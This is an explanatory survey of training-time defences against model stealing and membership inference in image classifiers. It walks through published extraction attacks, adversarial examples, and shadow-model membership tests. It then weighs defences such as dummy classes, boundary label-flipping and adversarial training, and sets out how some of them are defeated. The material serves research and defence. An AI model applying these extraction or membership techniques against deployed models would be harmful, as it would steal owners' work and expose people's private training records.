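# Training-time defences against model stealing and membership inference

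## What do model stealing and membership inference take from a trained model?

Model stealing and membership inference are attacks on machine-learning models that outsiders can query. In model stealing, also called model extraction, an attacker sends inputs to the model, collects its answers and trains a copy on them. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in the model's training data. Both attacks can work using only the model's ordinary answers, without a break-in. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks by where they start and what they reach, with stealing as model-to-model and membership inference as model-to-data. Training-time defences change how the owner trains the model to try to make its final weights (the numbers that training adjusts) reveal less.

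Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as an image or a row of a table, computes a raw score for each class (a logit) and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The class with the highest probability is the label. All inputs that receive the same label form a decision region, and two regions meet at a decision boundary. Companies often sell access to a classifier through an interface that returns its answers but hides its weights and training data. *Knockoff Nets* (2018), a study of copying image classifiers, reported that image recognition typically cost one to two dollars per thousand queries. Some interfaces return a soft label, which gives a probability for every class, while others return a hard label, which gives only the top class.

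A model thief has inputs and wants a working model without paying for data, labelling and training. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) add a second motive, reconnaissance: an attacker who holds a copy can inspect its internals and use it to prepare other attacks on the original. A membership inference attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the model's training data.

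### Training a copy

The attacker chooses inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the victim model $V$ answers each of them, and the attacker adjusts the weights $\theta$ of a copy $C_\theta$ until its answers match:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(V(x_i),\, C_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

The loss $L$ measures disagreement. A common choice is cross-entropy, $-\sum_k V_k(x) \log C_k(x)$, where $k$ runs over the classes and the victim's answer replaces the true label.

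A soft label teaches the copy more than a hard one because it includes the runner-up classes and their probabilities. Withholding soft labels still gives the owner only limited protection. In the *Knockoff Nets* experiments, a copy of a 256-class victim trained on only the top labels reached 0.76 to 0.84 of the accuracy of a copy trained on full probabilities. The fraction was 0.96 with the top five probabilities and 0.99 with all probabilities rounded to two decimals.

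Copying of this kind is a hostile use of distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Developers often soften the teacher's probabilities first with a temperature $T$, replacing each $p_k$ by $p_k^{1/T}$ and rescaling so that they sum to one. At $T = 2$, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the small ones count for more in the student's training. In self-distillation, the student learns the teacher's outputs on the teacher's own training data. A legitimate developer has things that a thief lacks, such as the original data, the true labels and the logits. In a reference case in *Knockoff Nets*, the copy trained on the victim's own images, using only the victim's soft labels. On the 256-class task, that copy scored 82.6%, against 78.8% for the victim, an improvement the paper attributes to the regularising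 effect of soft labels.

How good a copy is depends on what the attacker wants it for. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the copy gives the true label. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the victim's label, right or wrong:

$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr_x\big[\arg\max_k C_k(x) = \arg\max_k V_k(x)\big]$$

If the victim model misclassifies huskies as wolves, a high-fidelity copy makes the same mistake, which lowers its accuracy. An attacker who wants a working product cares about accuracy, while one doing reconnaissance cares more about fidelity.

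An attacker with the right images may need few queries to copy a model accurately. Jagielski and colleagues gave their attacker the victim's own training images without the labels, which is a generous assumption. The attacker used a semi-supervised method, which learns from unlabelled images alongside the few that the victim labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 250 queries produced a copy with 88% accuracy and 4,000 queries produced one with 93.3%, compared with 95.75% for the victim.

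Full fidelity is harder to reach. The starting weights and the order of the data are random, so even two models trained on identical data disagree on some inputs. Jagielski and colleagues measured this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. An attacker with the victim's exact training set reached about 93.4% fidelity on test images, and fixing all the randomness the researchers could control raised that only to 93.7%. On uniformly random inputs, agreement was 60.2%. This matters when interpreting the results of any defence, because even a copy of an undefended model falls short of full fidelity, and far short on unusual inputs.

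A copy can behave like the victim without having the same weights. For example, ReLU neurons output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. Multiplying one neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. An attacker can't distinguish the two versions by querying them, and so can at best recover the weights up to such changes. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) describes an attack that tries to do this by calculation instead of by training a copy.

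### Where the queries come from

A thief rarely has the victim model's training data. The simplest workaround is to query the model with natural images from another source. Most of these queries are out-of-distribution, meaning they are unlike the data the model was trained to handle. *Knockoff Nets* tested this on four victim models with 60,000 images drawn at random from ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs.

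| Victim's task | Victim's classes also found in the query images | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% |

The bird copy had seen almost none of the species it had to name. Its training data was mostly photographs of other things, labelled with the victim's probabilities over bird species, but the copy could still learn useful behaviour from them. A guided version of the attack learns which categories of image are worth sending. When the pool included the victim's own images, this version reached 68.3% on the birds after 10,000 queries instead of 60,000, but it gained much less when the pool did not include them. Against a commercial face-analysis service, about $30 of queries was enough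 to train copies with 0.76 to 0.82 of the service's accuracy. The attack is still a standard test, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of its two extraction methods.

The choice of query images matters, and more for some victims than for others. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) used several sets of images to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. Images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset, produced a copy with 93.5% accuracy. Photographs of house numbers produced at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits 37.2%. A victim that classified house numbers was much easier to copy, and even random noise produced a copy with over 84% accuracy.

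To do without a suitable collection, Truong and colleagues trained a second network, a generator $G$, to make the queries. It turns random noise $z$ into an image. The copy trains to agree with the victim on that image, while the generator trains to find images on which they disagree:

$$\min_{C} \max_{G} \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[L\big(V(G(z)),\, C(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The attack alternates between training the generator and training the copy, so the generator keeps producing images that the copy still gets wrong. Training the generator requires knowing how the victim's output changes with the image. The attacker cannot see inside the victim to compute this, so the attack estimates it by nudging the image in random directions and querying again. The attack uses the sum of absolute differences between the two models' logits as its loss, because the usual distillation loss gives the generator almost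 no signal once the copy and victim nearly agree. The attacker reconstructs the victim's logits from its output probabilities.

The resulting copy reached 99% of the victim's accuracy on house numbers after 2 million queries, and 92% on CIFAR-10 after 20 million. *MAZE* (2020) describes a similar attack that also uses a generator and estimated gradients. At the prices quoted in *Knockoff Nets*, 20 million queries would cost $20,000 to $40,000, a lot for a ten-class image classifier. Data-free stealing is more worrying where the training data are rare, or where the model runs on a device the attacker has and queries are free.

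An older way of making queries starts from a handful of real inputs and looks for the victim's decision boundaries. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, needed only hard labels for it. The attacker labels a small seed set $S_0$ by querying the victim, trains a first copy on it, and then computes the copy's Jacobian, the table of how each output changes with each component of the input. Every input then yields a new one, a step of size $\lambda$ away in the direction in which the copy's output for the assigned label changes:

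$$S_{\rho+1} = \{x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(J_C[\tilde V(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\} \cup S_\rho$$

Here $\tilde V(x)$ is the victim's hard label, $J_C[\tilde V(x)]$ is the row of the Jacobian for that label, and sgn keeps only the sign of each entry. The attacker queries the victim on the enlarged set, retrains the copy and repeats. The set doubles each round, and so does the number of queries. Papernot and colleagues also give a variant that extends only a random sample in later rounds.

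Their main target was a digit classifier with 94.97% accuracy, hosted by the company MetaMind. A copy they trained from 150 seed images reached only 81.2%. For a second copy, they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and doubled the set six times to get 6,400 inputs; this copy reached 67%. Both are poor copies by the standard of *Knockoff Nets*, but the researchers wanted them only for preparing adversarial examples. MetaMind's model misclassified up to 84.24% of the examples they built on the first copy and 78.72% of those they built on the second. A defence that lowers a copy's accuracy may therefore still leave it useful for preparing attacks on the original model.

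### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Papernot and colleagues show a stop sign that looks unaltered to a person but that a network classifies as a yield sign. The fast gradient sign method is a quick way to make such examples. It computes how the model's loss on the true label $y$ changes with each pixel, then shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss: $\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y))$. An attacker who has a copy of a model can compute this gradient on the copy. The resulting change often makes the original misclassify the input too, because the two models have similar decision boundaries.

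Adversarial training is the usual countermeasure. The developer generates adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the model their correct labels:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the most damaging change $\delta$ within a budget $\varepsilon$, normally by taking several gradient steps, because an exact search is infeasible. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the altered input correctly. In effect, the developer tries to push the decision boundary at least $\varepsilon$ away from the training examples. The procedure multiplies the computation needed for training and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. It is designed for robustness, so any effect on model stealing or membership inference is a side effect.

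### Telling members from non-members

Training lowers a model's loss on one specific set of records. Some of what the model learns also applies to new records, but a large network can also fit the quirks of individual examples, including wrong labels. It therefore tends to be more confident, and more often right, on records it trained on, and this gap grows as the model overfits more. Suppose a model classifies all its training records correctly and 80% of new ones. An attacker who labels every correctly classified record a member, and every other record a non-member, identifies all the members and a fifth of the non-members correctly, which is already better than guessing.

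Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, frame membership inference as a hypothesis test, with "the record was not in the training data" as the null hypothesis. The simplest test classifies a record as a member if the model's confidence in its label is above a threshold, or equivalently if the loss is below one. The attacker can set the threshold from the model's answers to records that were certainly not in the training data. Using one threshold for all records is crude because an easy record outside the training data can have a lower loss than a hard one in it.

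In a shadow-model attack, the attacker trains models of their own to learn how a model's answers on its training records (members) differ from its answers on other records (non-members). The attacker gathers data resembling the victim's training data, trains several shadow models on different parts of it, and notes which records each one was trained on. The attacker then trains a classifier to tell members from non-members by the shadow models' answers, and applies it to the victim's answer on the record in question. Later attacks use shadow models to correct for how hard each record is to predict. They estimate how a model that wasn't trained on the record would respond, and test whether the victim's response differs from that estimate by more than expected.

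Two rates describe a membership inference attack. The true-positive rate is the share of members that it identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups, can hide the harm. Suppose there are 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. An attack that labels 6,000 of the members and 4,000 of the non-members as members has a balanced accuracy of 60%, but two in five of those labels are wrong. Another attack labels only 200 members and 10 non-members as members. Its balanced accuracy is about 51%, barely better than chance, but about 95% of those labels are right, so it still exposes 200 people. Chen and colleagues therefore report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. They also distinguish an attacker, who must tune the attack on outside data, from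 an auditor, who knows the true members and tunes the attack to find the worst case.

### Changing the weights or guarding the answers

Most defences against model stealing leave the model unchanged and act later. Output perturbation alters the probabilities before the user sees them, query detection looks for suspicious sequences of inputs, and watermarking embeds a signature that lets an owner recognise a stolen copy. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, reviewed more than 100 papers on stealing and found that output perturbation and monitoring were the most common defences. Changing the weights instead gives protection that does not depend on detecting the attacker, can still work when the interface returns only hard labels, and stays with the model if it ships on a device. Repeating a query does not help the attacker either, because the same weights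 give the same answer; Oliynyk and colleagues describe an attack that used duplicate queries to see through noise that a defence had added to the outputs. However, a provider can retune a filter quickly, while a new attack may require retraining the model. The altered weights also serve every user, so any loss of accuracy affects honest users too. Except for DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise during training to provably limit what any example can reveal, these methods are supported mostly by experiments, which show only how well they resist the attacks tested.

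## How can reshaping decision regions spoil a stolen copy?

A copy with the same decision boundaries as the victim model labels every input as the victim does. A thief who pays for each query has good reason to send inputs near the boundaries, because those answers reveal most about where the boundaries lie. A developer can exploit this by training the model to give misleading answers to some of the inputs a thief is likely to send, while still labelling ordinary inputs correctly. Adversarial training also moves boundaries, and some defences train the victim against a simulated thief. The method considered here adds dummy classes, which are extra output classes that match no real category.

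### Why queries near the boundary are worth more

Model stealing closely resembles active learning, in which a learning algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled instead of taking a random sample. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) formalised this link, treating the thief as the learner and the victim model as the source of labels. The closest match is query synthesis, a kind of active learning in which the learner can make up any input, however unlike real data. If a query-synthesis algorithm can learn a type of model to within some error using $q$ queries, a thief can steal a model of that type with the same $q$ queries by running the algorithm and sending its queries to the victim.

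The simplest example has one feature and two classes, with a threshold between them. A learner who labels random inputs needs roughly $1/\eta$ of them to get the error down to $\eta$. A learner who can choose inputs does a binary search, querying the middle of the remaining interval and discarding the half that cannot contain the threshold. That takes about $\log_2(1/\eta)$ queries. For an error of 0.001, random inputs take roughly 1,000 queries and binary search takes roughly 10, with the later ones all close to the threshold. With $d$ features and a linear boundary, the counts grow roughly as $d/\eta$ and $d\log(1/\eta)$, the second under some assumptions about the data. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that $0.09 of queries at Amazon's prices was enough to steal most linear classifiers, using only hard labels.

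For curved boundaries, they had the thief repeatedly generate random inputs, query the victim on the one closest to the current copy's boundary, and retrain the copy. On kernel support vector machines, which are classifiers with curved boundaries, this improved on an earlier adaptive attack by a factor of 5 to 224. *Efficient Model Extraction* (2024) describes a related attack that uses an evolutionary algorithm to look for inputs on which the victim has low confidence, since these tend to lie near a boundary. An abstract published by IACR, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, describes an attack that determines all the weights of a ReLU network from the shape of its boundaries alone.

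Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, studied where a thief's queries end up if the thief optimises them. The victim was a linear classifier with two features, and the defender could choose among 48 sine-wave distortions of its answers. An algorithm adjusted 200 random queries to make the copy as accurate as possible, while shifting the defender towards the distortions that hurt the copy most. By the 90th round, some queries lay on the defended model's boundary, and others had moved from areas where the defence flipped labels to areas where it did not.

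This was a small test, and only some of the queries reached the boundary. It supports defending boundaries, but a thief can also do well without looking for them, as the attack in *Knockoff Nets* does by sending ordinary photographs. The movement away from flipped labels suggests that dummy classes may not work well, because a thief might learn to avoid misleading regions in the same way.

### Beowulf and the null class

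Gong and colleagues presented Beowulf, a defence against model stealing, at the ACM CCS security conference in 2024. According to Wang and Luan, it adds adversarial dummy classes during the victim model's training to reshape the decision boundaries, so that a copy learns the wrong boundaries and has lower fidelity. Wang and Luan explain the idea in one sentence but do not report how Gong and colleagues build the dummy examples, what the interface returns for a query in a dummy region, which datasets and attacks they used, how accurate the copies were or how much accuracy the victim lost. Their description is therefore not enough to judge how well Beowulf works.

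To add a dummy class, the developer gives a $K$-class classifier at least one extra output, then mixes extra inputs into the training data and labels them with the dummy class. Training with the usual cross-entropy loss raises the dummy logit on those inputs and on similar ones. The inputs for which the dummy logit is largest form a new decision region in space that previously belonged to the real classes. The effect on a thief depends on where the developer places the extra inputs and what the interface returns for queries near them.

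Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, explored an earlier version of the idea to address adversarial examples rather than theft. An ordinary classifier has to assign every input, even random noise, to a real class. Roos illustrated this with three-pixel images in which two adjacent pixels formed either a downward or an upward ramp. After ordinary training, the two decision regions filled the whole space of possible images, although real ramps occupied only a few small pockets of it. Roos then replaced half of the ramps in training with random noise, labelled as a null class. The ramp regions shrank to fit tightly around the real ramps, and the null region covered the rest of the space.

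Random noise works less well on larger images because there are so many possible inputs. Even the small images of handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset allow more than $10^{1888}$. Roos therefore added null examples made by averaging two different digits, and others made by cutting digits into tiles and shuffling them. Accuracy on normal digits stayed at about 99%, slightly below the ordinary model's. Models trained on noise alone resisted adversarial examples only a little better than the ordinary model, but models trained on a variety of null examples misclassified almost none, mostly because they labelled them null.

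The averaged digits are the most relevant to stealing because they put null examples between the real classes, where a thief looking for a boundary would query. However, Roos made the adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method on the ordinary model, so an attacker who targeted the null-trained models directly might do better. The best null-trained model also rejected nearly all images with a perturbation above 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, including many that a person could read easily. A thief with no realistic inputs could also use null answers to search for some, because a null answer shows that the input is unlike the training data.

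### A boundary learned from eight queries

An invented example shows how a dummy region could spoil a copy. Inputs are points in a square, with horizontal position $u$ and vertical position $v$, both between 0 and 1. The victim labels a point A if $u < 0.4 + 0.2v$ and B otherwise, so its boundary is a straight line from (0.4, 0) to (0.6, 1). Genuine inputs are spread evenly over the part of the square where $v \geq 0.25$, but the thief doesn't know this.

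The thief assumes that the boundary is straight and runs a binary search of four queries along the bottom edge and another four along the top. On the bottom edge, the answers at $u$ = 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375 are B, A, A and B, so the boundary must cross the edge between 0.375 and 0.4375. The thief takes the midpoint, 0.406. The search along the top gives 0.594. The line through these two points agrees with the victim on 99.7% of genuine inputs.

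Now suppose the developer retrains the victim with a dummy region covering the rectangle where $u$ is between 0.4 and 0.9 and $v$ is below 0.2, and the interface reports every dummy answer as A. No genuine input falls in the rectangle, so the change does not affect honest users. When the thief searches along the bottom, the queries at $u$ = 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375 now return A, A, A and B, so the thief places the crossing at 0.906. The copy's boundary then leans the wrong way and cuts through the genuine B inputs.

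| Victim | Where the thief searches | Copy's fidelity on genuine inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No dummy region | Bottom and top edges | 99.7% |
| Dummy region | Bottom and top edges | 81.4% |
| Dummy region | Along $v$ = 0.25 and the top edge | 99.2% |

The last row shows a thief who has some idea of what genuine inputs look like. This thief avoids the dummy region by searching along $v$ = 0.25 instead of the bottom edge, and gets a copy nearly as good as before, again using eight queries. The attacker in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, who had the victim's training images, would have little reason to enter such a region.

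The trap also depends on reporting dummy answers as a real class. If the interface returned the dummy label openly, or refused to answer, the thief would see that the first three queries had hit something odd and could search at a different height. But the disguise also gives any honest user with an unusual input a wrong label with no warning. Finally, the thief in the example fits a straight line to very few answers. With more queries and a more flexible copy, a thief could learn the outline of the rectangle along with the rest of the boundary, and the defence would only have increased the number of queries needed.

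### Randomising answers near the boundary

A provider can also protect the boundary without retraining. The boundary differentially private layer, or BDPL, is a filter that sits between a two-class model and its users. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, start by defining a sensitive zone of all inputs within a distance $\Delta$ of the boundary of the model $f$:

$$Z_\Delta = \{x : \mathrm{dist}(x, f) < \Delta\}$$

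Outside the zone, users get the model's own label. Inside it, the layer flips the label with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sqrt{e^{2\varepsilon}-1}}{2+2e^{\varepsilon}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a privacy budget that the provider chooses. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the layer flips half of the labels, which makes them pure noise, and larger budgets mean fewer flips. At 0.01, the value in the experiments, the formula gives about 46%. The layer also stores its answers, so repeating a query does not produce a fresh random label.

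To check whether a query is in the zone, the layer moves each feature up and down by $\Delta$, one at a time, and tests whether the model's label changes. With $d$ features, this takes $2d$ extra predictions, or 226 for a record in the mushroom dataset, one of two that Zheng and colleagues used. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so it would need 6,144.

Zheng and colleagues prove a limit on what a thief can learn from two answers in the zone. Given both answers, the odds that the true labels are the same rather than different stay between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$. They conclude that no number of queries will locate the boundary more precisely than the zone does, but the bound they prove covers only two answers at a time. As long as the layer flips fewer than half of the labels, the true label is still the more likely answer, and a thief can combine the answers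 to many different queries from the same neighbourhood. At a flip rate of 46%, a majority vote over about 540 queries from the same side of the boundary would be right about 95% of the time.

The experiments also show that protection weakens as the thief sends more queries. Xian and colleagues plotted the figures that Zheng and colleagues reported. With 1,000 queries, the layer left about 90% of answers unaltered and the copy's fidelity was about 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. By 20,000 queries, the share of unaltered answers had fallen towards 80% and fidelity had risen towards the same level. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) gives the copy's fidelity as close to 90% when the thief sends many queries, and criticises Zheng and colleagues for not examining how to choose the privacy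 budget.

Flipping labels at the same rate everywhere is weaker still. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' tests, it raised the price of stealing a linear classifier from $0.09 to $3.65. A defence that made the change depend on the query worked better against active learners, but an ordinary learning algorithm could still defeat it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues concluded that preventing theft may require giving up some accuracy.

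Xian and colleagues calculated the loss of accuracy in an idealised case. Suppose the thief's queries and the users' inputs follow the same distribution, 10% of them fall in the zone, and the layer flips half of the labels there. Users then get wrong answers 5% of the time. The thief cannot tell the true model from one that gives the opposite label throughout the zone, if such a model exists. Choosing between the two at random gives an average fidelity of 95%, so the copy loses 5% on average, the same as the users.

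A dummy region can avoid this trade-off if it lies where thieves query and honest users do not, as in the eight-query example. It also needs no extra predictions for each query. The main drawback is that the model must be retrained. *ADS-C* (2026), which proposes a way to protect classifiers from distillation, notes that training-time defences also need the original training data, which can make them infeasible for deployed systems.

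### An attack on dummy classes

Dummy classes have been tested more severely as a defence against adversarial examples. DUCAT, which Yanyun Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each of the $K$ real classes its own dummy, so the model has $2K$ outputs. To limit the loss of accuracy from adversarial training, DUCAT trains the model to put an altered image of class $y$ in the dummy class $y+K$ instead of in $y$. The prediction rule then converts $y+K$ back to $y$, so the user still gets the right label.

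DUCAT looked strong under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks for measuring robustness. AutoAttack tries to make any other logit larger than the true class's logit $z_y$. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, point out that the easiest logit to raise is the dummy's. The attack pushes the image into the dummy region, where the prediction rule converts the answer back to the correct class. To change the label that the user sees, an attack has to beat both outputs at once:

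$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) < \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i$$

Their own attack, DAWA, lowers the scores of the true class and its dummy together. It gives the true class a weight of $\alpha = 1/(1+e^{-c(z_y - z_{y+K})})$ and the dummy a weight of $1-\alpha$, so whichever score is currently larger gets most of the weight. The constant $c$ sets how sharply the weight shifts between them.

Yu and colleagues attacked DUCAT combined with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 levels. The model classified 58.61% of images correctly under AutoAttack but only 29.52% under the strongest version of DAWA. With two other kinds of adversarial training, accuracy fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with standard adversarial training fell from 25.20% to 10.55%. DAWA was also much faster, reducing accuracy more within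 three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900.

None of this shows that Beowulf fails. DAWA needs the victim's weights to compute gradients, and it needs to know which dummy belongs to which class. A thief with only query access has neither, and Yu and colleagues did not train any copies. The two defences also use dummy classes differently. DUCAT converts a dummy answer into the correct label, which a thief could train on, whereas a dummy region meant to spoil a copy has to return something unhelpful.

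AutoAttack is a demanding test, but it made one DUCAT model look about twice as robust as it was because its objective did not account for dummy classes. The usual stealing attacks have a similar weakness, since they treat every answer as genuine. Poor copies from those attacks would therefore not show how well the defence works against an adaptive attack. A thief who knew about the dummy regions could discard queries that returned a dummy label, or give the copy a matching extra class. If the interface disguised the dummy answers, the thief could still use only realistic inputs.

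Dummy regions should therefore be most useful against thieves who have no realistic inputs. The data-free attack by Truong and colleagues would be a natural test, because many of its generator's queries could fall in misleading dummy regions.

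## Does adversarial training make a model harder to copy?

Developers use adversarial training for robustness, but it also moves the decision boundaries that a thief tries to copy. *Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) found that it made models easier to copy. *A Comprehensive Defense Framework Against Model Extraction Attacks* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a defence against model stealing and found that it made copies less accurate. Most of the measured effects are small, and newer attacks copy adversarially trained models fairly well. An owner who needs robustness still has good reason to use adversarial training, but should not rely on it to prevent theft.

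### Why crossing the boundary could take more queries

A thief with only a few real inputs can alter them to make synthetic queries. The thief makes adversarial examples on the copy and sends them to the victim, looking for pairs of similar inputs that get different labels. A decision boundary must lie between the inputs in each pair. Jiang and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes these pairs harder to find, because it teaches the victim to keep the same label when an input changes slightly.

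Suppose an input lies 0.02 from the boundary and the thief moves it by 0.03 with each query. The first query crosses the boundary and locates it to within 0.03. If adversarial training pushes the boundary out to 0.08, the thief needs three queries to cross it. With hard labels, the first two show only that the boundary is further away. Soft labels reveal more, because the probabilities shift as the input gets closer. If this argument is right, adversarial training should protect a model more when the interface returns hard labels. It should offer little protection against a thief who sends ordinary photographs, as in *Knockoff Nets*, and never tries to cross a boundary.

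Jiang and colleagues made adversarial training the first phase of a framework called AMAO. The other three phases act after training:

- A detector flags a query if the model's highest probability, softened with a temperature, falls below a threshold. A user with many flagged queries counts as suspicious.
- Suspicious users get some wrong answers, one in sixteen in the main tests. AMAO picks queries on which the model is confident and returns the least likely class. It repeats the same wrong answer for similar images, so that the thief does not notice a contradiction.
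- If the owner later suspects that a model is a copy, the owner checks whether it gives the same wrong answers.

Adversarial training supports the detector, because a thief who has to send more queries is easier to catch.

### Testing adversarial training on its own

Jiang and colleagues tested the training phase on its own, using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. For each dataset they trained one victim normally and another adversarially, then copied both with three attacks. JBDA-TR refines the Jacobian method that Papernot and colleagues used, moving each image in small steps towards randomly chosen classes. Cloudleak makes adversarial examples and uses the victim's outputs to fine-tune a pre-trained network. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, both attacks started from 100 real images and used about 10,000 queries. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, they started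 from 1,000 images and used about 100,000 queries. The third attack, Knockoff Nets, sent the victim 13,000 to 60,000 images from other datasets. Each copy had the same architecture as its victim, which favours the thief.

The copies of adversarially trained victims were always less accurate, and the difference was larger with hard labels. The larger effect with hard labels fits the argument about crossing boundaries, but that argument does not explain the lower accuracy under Knockoff Nets, an attack that does not try to cross them. One possible explanation is that adversarial training made the victims less accurate, so the copies learned from worse answers. Jiang and colleagues report that the whole framework reduces accuracy by less than 3%. They also state that fidelity followed the same pattern as accuracy, but give no figures. If fidelity did fall, the victims' lower accuracy cannot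 be the whole explanation.

They tested thieves who knew about each of the other three phases, but not one who adapted to the adversarial training. They reasoned that knowing about it would not help someone who only wants to copy the model's behaviour. This is doubtful, since a thief who expects a more distant boundary can take longer steps. The thief's altered images don't have to look natural, as they would if they had to fool a person.

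Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that AMAO is less effective against a thief who has all of the victim's training images without their labels. Such a thief, like the attacker in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, can learn a lot from the images themselves and does not need synthetic queries. Jiang and colleagues suggest countering this by checking incoming queries against the training images.

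### How much the training phase contributes

*RADEP* (Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that also combines adversarial training with query detection, altered answers and ownership checks. It makes adversarial examples with three methods and periodically adds new examples, including ones that succeeded in simulated attacks. The tests use the same victims, datasets and query budgets as those of Jiang and colleagues. For JBDA-TR, Chakraborty and colleagues report the copy's accuracy with adversarial training alone and with the whole framework.

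| Victim's images | Answers | Copy's accuracy, no defence | Adversarial training only | All of RADEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Hard | 91.2% | 88.9% | 65.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Hard | 79.3% | 77.9% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hard | 42.8% | 42.1% | 30.9% |
| ImageNette | Hard | 51.3% | 47.2% | 43.9% |
| MNIST | Soft | 95.6% | 91.9% | 78.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Soft | 81.4% | 82.5% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Soft | 44.0% | 43.1% | 34.5% |
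| ImageNette | Soft | 55.8% | 54.9% | 46.4% |

On average, adversarial training lowered the copy's accuracy by about two points with hard labels and one point with soft labels. The whole framework lowered it by about 15 points with hard labels and 14 with soft labels, so most of the protection against this attack came from the phases that act after training. With soft labels on Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training raised the copy's accuracy by a point, although Chakraborty and colleagues write that it consistently lowered the copies' accuracy.

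Differences this small could be due to chance, and Chakraborty and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between runs. They also do not report the victims' accuracy before and after adversarial training, so the copies may have lost no more accuracy than the victims did. They describe RADEP as resilient to adaptive attackers in the abstract, but they report no experiment with one.

### Evidence that it makes copying easier

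Khaled and colleagues used only the Knockoff Nets attack and gave the thief soft labels. Their victims classified MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN house numbers. The thief queried the digit classifier with Fashion-MNIST images and the other two with downsized ImageNet photographs, up to 50,000 in all, and trained copies with a different architecture from the victim's. In the best cases, copies of adversarially trained victims reached up to 1.2 times the accuracy and fidelity of copies of ordinary victims, with less than three-quarters of the queries.

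The advantage was largest when the thief sent few queries. On house numbers, 15,000 queries produced a copy with 57.2% accuracy from the ordinary victim and one with 65.4% from a victim trained on adversarial examples with a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.10$. These examples were made by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. The accuracies were 71.7% and 76.3% at 25,000 queries, and 84.3% and 85.7% at 50,000. One of the other adversarially trained victims gave a slightly worse copy than the ordinary victim at 50,000 queries. The published figures probably contain an error, because two victims trained in different ways have identical results to two decimal places at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries.

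Khaled and colleagues point out that adversarial training changes the victim's probabilities as well as its decision boundaries, but they do not test why it might help a thief. A robust model's output has to change slowly as the input changes, and a smoother function may be easier to learn from few examples. Its probabilities may also be less extreme, which would give the thief more information about the runner-up classes.

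### Can the two results be reconciled?

Khaled and colleagues found that adversarial training helped thieves who send ordinary images and see soft labels. They did not test thieves who make synthetic queries and see only hard labels, so their results do not contradict the argument about crossing boundaries. But the type of attack does not seem to explain why their results differ from those of Jiang and colleagues, who also ran Knockoff Nets with soft labels and still got less accurate copies from adversarially trained victims. On MNIST, both groups even used Fashion-MNIST images as queries.

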